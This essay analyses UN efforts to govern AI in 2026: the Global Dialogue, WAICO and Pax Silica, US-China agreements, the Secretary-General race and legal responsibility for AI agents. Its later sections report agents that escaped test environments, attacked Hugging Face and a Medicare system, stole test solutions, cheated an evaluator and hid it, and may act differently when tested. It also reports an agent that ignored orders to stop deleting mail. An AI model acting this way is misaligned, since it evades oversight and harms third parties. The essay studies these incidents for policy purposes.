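Having many bodies also means that if one government blocks progress in one place, others can continue elsewhere, and mistakes in one set of rules need not spread to all of them. Camelli and de Mooij themselves accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. For now the case for many bodies is stronger, mainly because a central one would need agreement that states have been unable to reach. The exception is the small set of dangers where a single country with weak rules can put all the others at risk.

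One speaker at the expert meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe suggested a middle way, in which the UN would act like the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating existing institutions and leaving others to write new frameworks. The comparison overstates the UN's authority, because the OECD and the G7 have not agreed to follow the UN as musicians follow a conductor. The UN would have to offer them something useful to gain their cooperation.

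Incident reports would be a good place to start. The OECD has an agreed set of categories for AI incidents, and speakers at the expert meeting discussed efforts to get more people to use it. Chatham House lists compatible incident reports among the things that countries could achieve by 2027. Governments in New York could recommend the OECD's categories to all UN members and ask for changes where they do not suit poorer countries. The OECD would supply the technical work and the UN its wider membership. If the UN instead creates its own categories, regulators will have to report the same incident under two systems.

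### The gap between civilian and military talks

Resolution 79/325 excludes military AI from the Global Dialogue. CFG, a European research centre, notes that the EU's AI Act and most national frameworks also do not cover defence. Military AI comes up instead in NATO, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. According to CFG, the Global Dialogue has no connection to these talks.

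Keeping military AI out of the Global Dialogue has a practical purpose. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) lists military uses among the areas of AI already too politicised for progress among many states. If the Dialogue covered them, disputes over weapons could easily take up both days, and some governments would send soldiers and diplomats instead of technology ministers. Speakers in Geneva raised military uses anyway. Guterres repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech, and the President of Iceland warned against letting machines decide to kill.

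CFG proposes a reporting line from the Global Dialogue to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which is a modest and good idea. If civilian testers found that a general-purpose model could help plan attacks, disarmament officials would want to know, and the Dialogue could pass on the finding without debating any army's use of AI. The Dialogue would find it harder to get information in return, because armed forces rarely publish how their systems fail.

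### Who pays

The first Global Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depended heavily on two small diplomatic missions. In his closing speech, Tammsaar thanked three staff members by name for 249 days of work, the exact time from the chairs' appointment to the end of the meeting. The OECD has permanent staff for AI, and the British safety institute has engineers who test models. A forum that relies on a few borrowed diplomats can host a discussion between such bodies, but it will struggle to follow up on what they agree.

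The shortage also affects who can attend. Linda Bonyo, who reported back on the human-rights discussion, said the average African participant had spent €2,500 to get to Geneva, while some others had spent only €200. She did not explain how she arrived at these figures, but visas and long flights make the difference plausible. Travel is one of the best things donors could fund, because the forum's main advantage is that everyone can come.

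Holding the Global Dialogue alongside an existing event saves money, and Chatham House recommended doing so in both 2025 and 2026. But in Geneva it was held alongside AI for Good, where industry has a strong presence, and in 2026 Chatham House added that the arrangement needs safeguards against undue corporate influence.

Donations carry a similar risk. In 2025 Chatham House reported that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which supports both the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, would apparently depend on voluntary funding, some of it from technology companies. A company could help pay for the secretariat of a forum that discusses how to regulate it. As with the Scientific Panel's donors, publishing the amounts and conditions would help, but governments could remove most of the problem by paying for the secretariat themselves. Any of the larger governments could do so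 at little expense, though the United States has been cutting its funding for the UN.

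## What can the UN do when the great powers disagree?

Even if every government at the Global Dialogue agreed on a rule for frontier AI, the rule might not bind the companies it was meant for, most of which are American or Chinese. The United States rejects global rules on AI, while China praises the UN and is founding its own AI organisation. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (2026), another obstacle is that private companies hold most of the capabilities and are competing fiercely with each other.

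When the great powers disagree, the UN can do little about how companies train their most powerful models, but it can do more for the countries that buy these models or suffer when one goes wrong.

### What each side wants from the UN

At the General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bloomberg quoted him there as opposing "any form of robust regulation". But earlier that month he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

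His administration has chosen voluntary guardrails at home. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release, and expressly rules out licences, Tanner and colleagues report. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" pact at the White House. It recommends outside auditors, but they would report to each company's own board and not to any public authority, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Washington is unlikely to let the UN impose oversight that it does not impose itself.

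China is much more supportive of the UN. Guterres (2026), in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, credits it with full support for the Global Digital Compact and with helping to advance the Assembly's first resolution on AI capacity-building. However, the position paper China submitted to UN cyber talks in July is organised around "digital sovereignty", the idea that each country may choose its own path in developing technology. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, describes this as the doctrine behind China's new AI organisation. A government that holds this view can support a forum where every state speaks and still refuse to let UN inspectors into its laboratories. Supporting the Global Dialogue has been easy for China so far, because the Dialogue has not required it to do anything.

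The European Union's request for a credible, independent scientific baseline is easier to meet. Roberto Viola of the European Commission made the request in Geneva, where he also warned against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Scientific Panel can provide much of this baseline without any agreement on rules, though the United States voted against appointing its members and AI companies hold much of the data. French President Macron wants countries to go further and build their own capacity to audit the models they use.

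The Group of 77 mainly wants access and capacity, as its statement in Geneva showed, though some members want more. President Lula of Brazil told the General Assembly that a handful of companies were bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, and he called for regulation of big technology companies. Help with access and skills is the easiest demand for the great powers to meet, and each of them now leads a grouping that offers partners similar help.

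### The World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Global Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, says WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software. Members of the American-led Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, want secure supplies of computer chips, AI equipment and the minerals that go into them.

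| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty organisation based in Shanghai | Non-binding declaration |
| Aims | Wider access to AI, common standards, open-source software | Secure supply chains for chips, AI and minerals |
| Members | 29 signatories in July 2026, 38 by August | 24 signatories by the end of June 2026 |
| Money or help on offer | China has separately pledged 5,000 training places over five years | Three grants of between $1 million and $50 million |
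| First practical step | China ratified the agreement in November 2026 | A pilot to track shipments through Panama's ports |

Neither grouping has promised much. President Xi pledged 1,000 training places a year (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), or about seven for each of the 134 countries in the Group of 77. The American grants could reach $150 million, a twentieth of the global fund that Guterres's advisers proposed, and they would pay for a system that speeds up shipments, not for training regulators.

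Participants at the July expert meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe were unimpressed by both WAICO and Pax Silica. They noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and saw it as more about optics than clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models. Several asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public framework or roadmap. WAICO has made a little progress since then. China's legislature has ratified the agreement, and the foreign ministry says it will now work on getting the organisation running, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026).

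WAICO's relationship with the UN is ambiguous. Its founding agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing, but China Economic Review describes it as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system. In a speech the next day, Guterres called WAICO the "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and praised China's open-source strategy as an enormous success. He had reason to be polite, since he wanted China's backing for his capacity-building network and his Global Fund for AI. But WAICO also plans to work on capacity and standards, so it may compete with the UN for the same donors and engineers. The speech also won't have reassured American officials who already suspect the UN of wanting to govern AI.

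Some countries refuse to choose between the two camps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* that states will manage their dependence on both powers instead of picking a side, and Kazakhstan fits this well. Belonging to both camps may become harder, because according to Stanciuc, Washington was drafting a letter in August to tell 35 countries that they cannot.

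If the letter goes out, the Global Dialogue will become more useful to these countries, because attending does not commit them to either camp. El Salvador's ambassador chaired the Geneva meeting less than two weeks after the country joined Pax Silica, and China still took part.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed without the UN

The United States and China do talk to each other about AI. Their negotiators discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except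 that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

A third agreement followed in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope is unclear because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of major operations, which might leave out a drone that picks a single target.

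No UN forum seems to have played a part in any of this. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the leaders reached the September agreements during the visit. When the General Assembly opened on 22 September, Guterres urged the leading AI countries to strengthen their dialogue, but their negotiators had already been discussing AI. Years of UN debate under the CCW may have made the principle of human control of weapons more familiar, but Bessent gave the credit to Trump and Xi.

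The agreements also coexist with a great deal of rivalry. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. The two governments can apparently cooperate to avoid an accident while each tries to slow or outpace the other.

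Public statements do not yet specify who would staff the incident channel, which incidents count or what a government should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The channel also leaves out all other countries. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Görgen reports that the company learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. The UN could keep a list of one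 responsible office in each of its 193 member states, with an agreed form for reporting incidents. This would cost very little and would not require the United States and China to settle their differences.

### Is a forum without the great powers idle?

The case against the UN's efforts has four steps:

1. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's advanced AI.
2. Only their home governments can force them to change how they develop it.
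3. Neither government has accepted a UN rule that would do this.
4. An agreement among the remaining countries would therefore leave the most dangerous systems as they are.

Events in 2026 mostly support this. Participants at the July expert meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantive in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. The two did cooperate that month, but they met in Washington and set the terms themselves.

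The second step is the weak point. Other governments cannot inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, but they are customers, they can make agreements with each other, and they can prepare for a time when the great powers are more willing to cooperate. Each of these replies has been at least loosely tested.

### Can buyers bind sellers?

A company that wants a country's business has to meet that country's conditions, wherever its headquarters are. The EU has hundreds of millions of consumers, so it can set rules for foreign companies. The transparency rules in its AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. But even a large market can become less willing to enforce its rules, and the EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

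In June, Trump ordered US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. This confirms that governments can use their purchasing power to influence AI companies, and that this influence can reduce safety.

Smaller buyers are in a weaker position. In July, after the US government had held up the release of Fable 5, an American frontier model, many members of Pax Silica were seeking reassurance that they would keep their access to such models. A country that is afraid of being cut off will hesitate to add conditions to its contracts. Competition helps, because firms that cannot get or afford American models are already turning to Chinese ones. The UN could also help by coordinating buyers. A company could ignore any one health ministry that put a safety test in its contracts, but it could not easily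 ignore forty that required the same test.

Purchasing rules for a single product do not cover what a developer does with its models internally. OpenAI's model entered the Australian system during an internal training and evaluation exercise, so no customer's product test would have caught it beforehand. A government could set conditions for the whole company instead, such as refusing to buy from any developer that fails to report an intrusion within three days. That would bring earlier warning but would not prevent the intrusion. The case against the UN's efforts therefore still largely holds for dangers that arise inside the laboratory.

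### Can middle powers agree among themselves?

UN bodies can still adopt agreements when a great power withdraws. In May 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement after the United States had announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization and had withdrawn from the negotiations. The Assembly's resolution calls on states to bring the agreement, including an annex, into force as soon as possible ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Even without the United States, the remaining countries had not resolved their hardest dispute, which they left to the annex. It was to settle how countries share samples of dangerous germs and the benefits that come from them, such as vaccines.

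The comparison with the pandemic talks also makes governing AI look easier than it is. China took part in those talks, and a country can watch for outbreaks at home whatever the United States does, but it has no such way to monitor a model that an American company has not yet released.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is more relevant and less encouraging. When it opened for signature in 2024, the organisation's Secretary General hoped for quick ratifications and called it a treaty of "potentially global reach", according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). It needs only five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, yet it was still not in force in February 2026. The great powers did not cause this delay, since the governments that support the treaty could have brought it into force without them.

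Middle powers are also less united than the term suggests. Germany and the Netherlands have joined Pax Silica, while Brazil and Indonesia have signed up to WAICO. South Korea's president told the General Assembly that his country would set up its own global AI hub. These governments could probably agree on how to report incidents or test medical software. Agreeing on limits to frontier AI would be much harder because several of them want to build it. Macron said in the same debate that France intends to take part in the frontier race.

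### Are prepared texts useful later?

Diplomats sometimes draft an agreement years before it can pass. In Geneva, they updated a draft ban on chemical weapons from year to year through most of the 1980s and finished it in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. The draft saved time once relations improved. But Washington and Moscow had helped write it all along, so it is not an example of other countries preparing a text without them.

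The Scientific Panel is a smaller example from AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) recalls that the writers' organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed an international panel to Guterres's advisers. The advisers recommended one in 2024, and the General Assembly created it in 2025. The paper credits its writers' own proposal, and others had similar ideas, but the sequence shows how a proposal can be adopted later, when conditions allow. However, the panel was easy to accept because it has no power to bind anyone.

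A better test of prepared texts came in September 2026, when Trump went within a few days from rejecting global control of AI to agreeing on an incident channel with China. The two governments still lacked a definition of a serious incident. The OECD already had categories for AI incidents, but neither government has said it will use them. This suggests that a prepared text is useful only if negotiators know about it and don't mind where it came from.

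According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the two governments also plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models. Governments at the New York session could offer a short list of incidents that always deserve a warning, such as an AI agent entering another state's computer systems. They would do better to present the list as a technical aid than as part of a global framework, since Trump has accepted technical cooperation with China but rejected a global framework from the UN.

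### What the next Secretary-General could change

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and he may have no successor by then. The General Assembly makes the appointment, but a candidate first has to pass the Security Council's usual test of nine votes and no veto, as Global Times' *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reports. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these results for four of the eight candidates in the secret poll of 30 November:

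| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

In the race to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General, Grynspan has enough Security Council votes but faces two possible vetoes, while Nusseibeh is one vote short and faces one possible veto. The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council cannot agree (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, 2026). Officials are considering appointing an acting chief or extending Guterres's term, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026).

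Hickok and colleagues call the choice of the next Secretary-General critical for AI governance, though it matters more for some parts than others. The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel can continue under a caretaker, because they have mandates from the General Assembly and the ambassadors who will chair the New York session are already at work. The four initiatives that Guterres promoted in Geneva are more exposed, because they depend heavily on a Secretary-General who calls presidents and company heads to ask for money and signatures. An acting Secretary-General would have little standing to do this, and a new one might prefer other causes, particularly with wars to deal with and a shrinking budget.

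The selection rule also favours caution. Both Washington and Beijing must be willing to tolerate the winner, and must be willing again five years later for the winner to get a second term. A candidate who campaigned for binding rules on American companies, or for inspections in China, would risk a veto. Guterres is near the end of his second term and no longer needs the Council's support for reappointment, which may be one reason he speaks so freely about AI.

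A more cautious successor to Guterres could still be useful. Participants at the July expert meeting agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances, and a new Secretary-General could try to win it by avoiding talk of global governance and asking for something specific, such as a contact office for AI incidents in every capital. That would mean less public pressure on both powers to accept independent oversight, but Guterres has applied that pressure for years and neither has given way, so the UN might not lose much by trying.

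## Were governance bodies built for machines that follow commands?

Guterres bases his case for independent oversight of AI on the limits of existing institutions, which he said "were built to govern machines that follow commands" and "are not ready for machines that decide". According to the official UN text, he was speaking at the opening session in Geneva on 6 July 2026, in the first of three warnings, which was about speed. He said AI had reached a billion people in two years, while the internet took 15, and that AI systems were already writing code and acting online with less and less human oversight.

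He was describing AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many actions with little instruction at each step. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* gives an example. A user asks an agent to find an old email. The search fails, so the agent rewrites its search script, installs software the script needs, and changes other settings because the new software causes a conflict. Each step looks reasonable, but the agent may end by reinstalling the whole system without asking.

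Guterres named no institution and gave no example of one that had failed, so his claim is hard to test as it stands. It is easier to test as four narrower claims:

- **Responsibility:** the law blames whoever gave the instruction, so nobody answers for an act that nobody ordered.
- **Approval:** regulators approve products on the assumption that they stay as tested.
- **Speed:** institutions are too slow to keep up with agents.
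- **Authority:** no international body has power over the companies that develop AI.

The claim about authority is true, and the claim about approval is partly true. The claim about speed fits the UN's record on AI but not what governments can do when they are frightened. The claim about responsibility is mostly wrong.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

Events soon provided evidence on all four. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past the limits of their test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. The agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

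In June, an OpenAI model also entered the Australian Medicare system. Anthropic reported similar incidents. In four of them, the company said, a misconfiguration had connected the test to the real internet while the models were told it was a simulation. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. Researchers had warned that this could happen when a system has a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said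 that all three conditions had now come together in a real system.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons. The immediate one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more worrying one is that today's training can leave agents with goals nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they did. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it does not find that uncertainty reassuring.

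The two lessons call for different institutions. An ordinary inspector with a checklist could have caught poor network security. If training produces goals that nobody chose, a more secure network only delays the problem. The evidence for the first lesson is stronger, since the agents plainly got out. The second rests partly on the agents' attempts to hide their cheating, and researchers disagree about how to interpret those attempts.

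### Who answers for an act that nobody ordered?

The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the standard text on when a country is legally responsible for harm abroad. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, drafted its articles over several decades. The articles are not a treaty, but they largely reflect customary law, which binds states without one. A state is responsible when conduct counts as its own, which lawyers call attribution, and breaches one of its international duties. Neither condition generally requires that anyone meant to do harm, though some duties do.

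Suppose an AI agent enters a hospital's network in another country without being told to, then wipes the appointment system. Whether the agent's home state is responsible depends on who was running the agent.

| Who runs the agent | Rule | Does the home state answer for the agent's act? |
|---|---|---|
| The state's armed forces | Articles 4 and 7 | Yes, even if the agent went against its instructions |
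| A company that exercises public powers under the state's law, such as a border-control contractor | Articles 5 and 7 | Yes, if it was using those powers at the time |
| A company that the state hired for a different operation | Article 8 | Probably only if the state closely controlled the operation |
| A company testing its own model | None | No |

The top row is the clearest answer to Guterres. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, this holds no matter who or what carried out the individual action. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys. Lawyers developed that rule for soldiers and police officers long before anyone built an AI agent, and CCDCOE's *State responsibility*,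 a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, applies it to cyber operations.

Article 8 comes closer to what Guterres describes. It covers private persons who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The legal scholar Mačák argues that these are three separate tests, which matters for AI agents. Suppose a government hires a company to probe one foreign network, and the company's agent strays into the hospital's network. The government would probably not be responsible under the instructions test, because it asked for something else, but it could still be responsible under the control test.

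But control is very hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American support for rebels in Nicaragua. It held that financing, organising and equipping them, selecting their targets and planning their operations did not amount to effective control of what they did. A war crimes tribunal later used a looser test of "overall control", but *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes that the International Law Commission kept the strict one. Chatham House finds that this high threshold often makes it hard to hold states responsible for hackers who work on their behalf. European and Chinese experts still differ on how the tests apply online, according to GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025).

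The bottom row of the table describes the incidents of summer 2026. No state is responsible for what a private company's agent does during a test. This gap has little to do with whether machines follow commands, because international law distinguishes between public and private conduct, and the conduct of an agent that obeyed its company perfectly would still be private. The home state would not have been responsible either if an employee of the company had broken into the hospital on a whim.

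The home state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1949 the same court held Albania responsible for mines in its waters, because it must have known about them and did not warn passing ships. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that states similarly have a duty of care when they let companies develop agents on their territory, though it calls this duty arguable and adds that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates factual causation (whether the harm would have happened anyway) from legal causation (whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough). In early 2026, a government could have said it did not expect agents to leave their tests and enter foreign systems. That defence is much weaker now, although no state has adopted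 a new rule.

Autonomy makes a bigger difference to individuals. Computer-crime laws typically punish people who knowingly enter a system without permission. An employee who broke into the hospital's system could go to prison, but an engineer who started a test and went home did not intend a break-in. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* therefore treats the problem as one of individual rather than state responsibility. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* describes a military version, in which a commander authorises a system long before it attacks and can later deny knowing what it would do.

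Civil law is better suited to such cases. Courts have long made employers pay for their employees' mistakes and keepers pay for harm done by their dangerous animals, regardless of who gave the order. The hospital could sue the company on similar grounds. It would face difficult questions about what caused the damage and what counts as reasonable care, as the Scientific Panel acknowledges, and some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover. The hospital might also have to sue in the company's home country, which is expensive.

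*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* is closer to Guterres's position, arguing that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent. This is too strong for attribution, since Article 4 does not require such intent. The paper is more persuasive about escalation, which used to be a human decision. An automated defence can block or reroute traffic across a border within seconds, so the officials who would normally explain their country's conduct may not yet know about it.

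### Can a regulator approve something that keeps changing?

Guterres named aviation as a technology that earned public trust, and aircraft show how approval works at its strictest. An aviation authority approves the design of each type of aircraft. The manufacturer needs further approval to change that design, and the authority can ground every aircraft of that type if a defect appears. Airliners fly for decades with new parts and new software, so regulators expect an aircraft to change after testing but assume that nobody will make an important change without telling them.

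That assumption has failed before. Late in the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave an automatic flight-control function more power over the aircraft than it had in the original safety assessment, and some of the officials reviewing the design did not know. Two 737 MAX crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killed 346 people.

Such changes are routine with AI agents, and the developer does not make all of them. An agent consists of a model and its tools, memory and permissions, and a customer can change the last three in an afternoon. A hospital might connect its email and payment systems to a model that testers approved for answering questions. The environment, one of the three conditions for loss of control, lies largely outside the model, so a test of the model alone would miss it.

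Approval could cover the installation as well as the product. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Scientific Panel, calls for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it". Liu of the United Nations University suggests checking that agents run in isolated environments with the fewest permissions they need, and that barriers outside the model stop dangerous actions. Such barriers are needed because an instruction to ask first can get lost in a long chain of steps. In one widely reported case, an agent sorting an AI researcher's inbox started deleting messages and did not respond to her instructions to stop.

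Agents that behave differently when tested are a more serious problem for regulators. Suppose a regulator will accept at most one serious intrusion per million tasks. If testers run three million tasks and see no intrusion, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below the limit. This calculation is valid only if the agent behaves the same way in use as in the test. An agent that can tell a test from real use could pass all three million tasks and exceed the limit in its first week of use. There is some evidence for this concern, as the Scientific Panel reports that OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

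People have designed machines to deceive regulators before. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million cars that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and the EU now requires road tests as well as laboratory ones. The equivalent for AI would be to keep measuring agents' behaviour after release. But investigators in the Volkswagen case could look for the code and the people who wrote it. Nobody writes such behaviour into an AI agent, and developers cannot yet reliably find or remove it. In July, according to Rudaw, the Scientific Panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

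The claim about approval is therefore right about tests but wrong about change. For decades, regulators have handled products that change, but none has a good method for testing a product that may recognise that it is being tested.

### Are institutions too slow?

The UN's timetable supports Guterres. The table starts with the Global Digital Compact and uses the Scientific Panel's two doubling times for the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

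| UN step | Months after the Compact | Task length if it doubles every 7 months | Task length if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | 11.1 | 3 times | 7 times |
| First Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 21.5 | 8 times | 41 times |
| Second Global Dialogue, May 2027 | 31.4 | 22 times | 231 times |

The last row extrapolates the trend. Even at the slower rate, the agents that governments discuss in New York will be able to complete tasks 22 times as long as agents could when the governments agreed to talk. Longer tasks do not make an agent 22 times as dangerous, but rules that rely on a person checking each step become outdated quickly.

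International institutions can move faster than this. The Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union at first told its neighbours nothing. Five months later, states adopted a treaty that requires them to notify other countries that a nuclear accident could affect. It entered into force a month after that. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could host the negotiations, but the process was quick mainly because governments on both sides of the Cold War wanted the treaty.

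The UN has also done some of its AI work quickly. The Scientific Panel published its brief 26 days after OpenAI and METR released their reports on the Hugging Face incident, and the Security Council met on frontier AI two days later. Experts and diplomats can evidently react within weeks. Most of the two years between the Compact and the first Global Dialogue went on negotiations over design, appointments and consultations, all of which governments could have shortened.

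OpenAI caused some of the delay in the summer of 2026. It did not tell the Australian government about the June intrusion until September, and even a fast regulator cannot respond to an incident it does not know about.

### Who has power over the developers?

Guterres is right that no international body can give orders to an AI company. The UN's AI Advisory Body had already made a similar point in 2024, writing in *Governing AI for Humanity* that compliance with AI norms "often rests on voluntarism".

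No international body has power over Boeing either. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for states but does not certify aircraft. The American aviation authority certifies Boeing's aircraft, and other countries usually accept its judgement. Similarly, national or regional regulators decide which medicines companies may sell. Both industries have home regulators that can refuse permission, but frontier AI in the United States does not. The June executive order gives the US government early access to powerful models only if their developers agree.

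Other countries also have more influence over aircraft than over agents. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day or so, and Europe and many other countries did the same before the United States acted. They could do this because an airliner needs permission to enter their airspace. A government can ban an AI product from its market, but the ban does not protect it from an agent that escapes from a test in California.

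The difference is greatest after an accident. Under international aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed it has a right to take part. The manufacturer does not choose the investigators. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let in three outside researchers, who worked on its premises for a total of six days. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

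Their work shows how much outside investigators can add. Earlier accounts suggested that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the researchers found that roughly 700 had done so over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for letting them in and for publishing its own report on the same day, but it could have refused, and another company may refuse next time. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also drew attention to what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

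METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The Scientific Panel says no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, which is an international reason for doing something like this. The Panel also raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a question of collective security, and not only of how companies run themselves. In the UN, the Security Council is responsible for collective security, and the United States and China both have vetoes there.

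### The reply: institutions govern people

Many critics of Guterres's view would say that institutions govern the people and companies that build and use machines, not the machines themselves. They would add that those people and companies remain subject to the law whatever the machines do.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) apply this argument to the Scientific Panel's brief. They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of the agents' set-up, because OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly. They accuse the panel of presenting a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They also object to language in the brief that suggests human motives, such as the statement that some agents "willingly" gave up a reward for the benefit of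 the group. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly argues that the word "rogue" obscures the important issues.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. The panel says in its brief that words like "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand, and that the behaviour follows from companies' choices about training, evaluation and deployment. Guterres also wants to hold AI makers to account, and said in the same speech that when a child is harmed, the answer must never be "the algorithm did it". This is in tension with his warning about machines that decide, because institutions can hold a maker to account without settling whether its machine decided anything.

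Tucker and colleagues have the better argument on responsibility, but they go too far in writing that, in technical terms, the system did not fail at all. OpenAI had asked its agents to complete a hacking test, not to attack another company. A developer that cannot predict which rules its product will break has a technical problem as well as a legal one. A court can make the developer pay for the damage, but that will not make its next model more predictable.

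Institutions also have long experience with things that obey no one:

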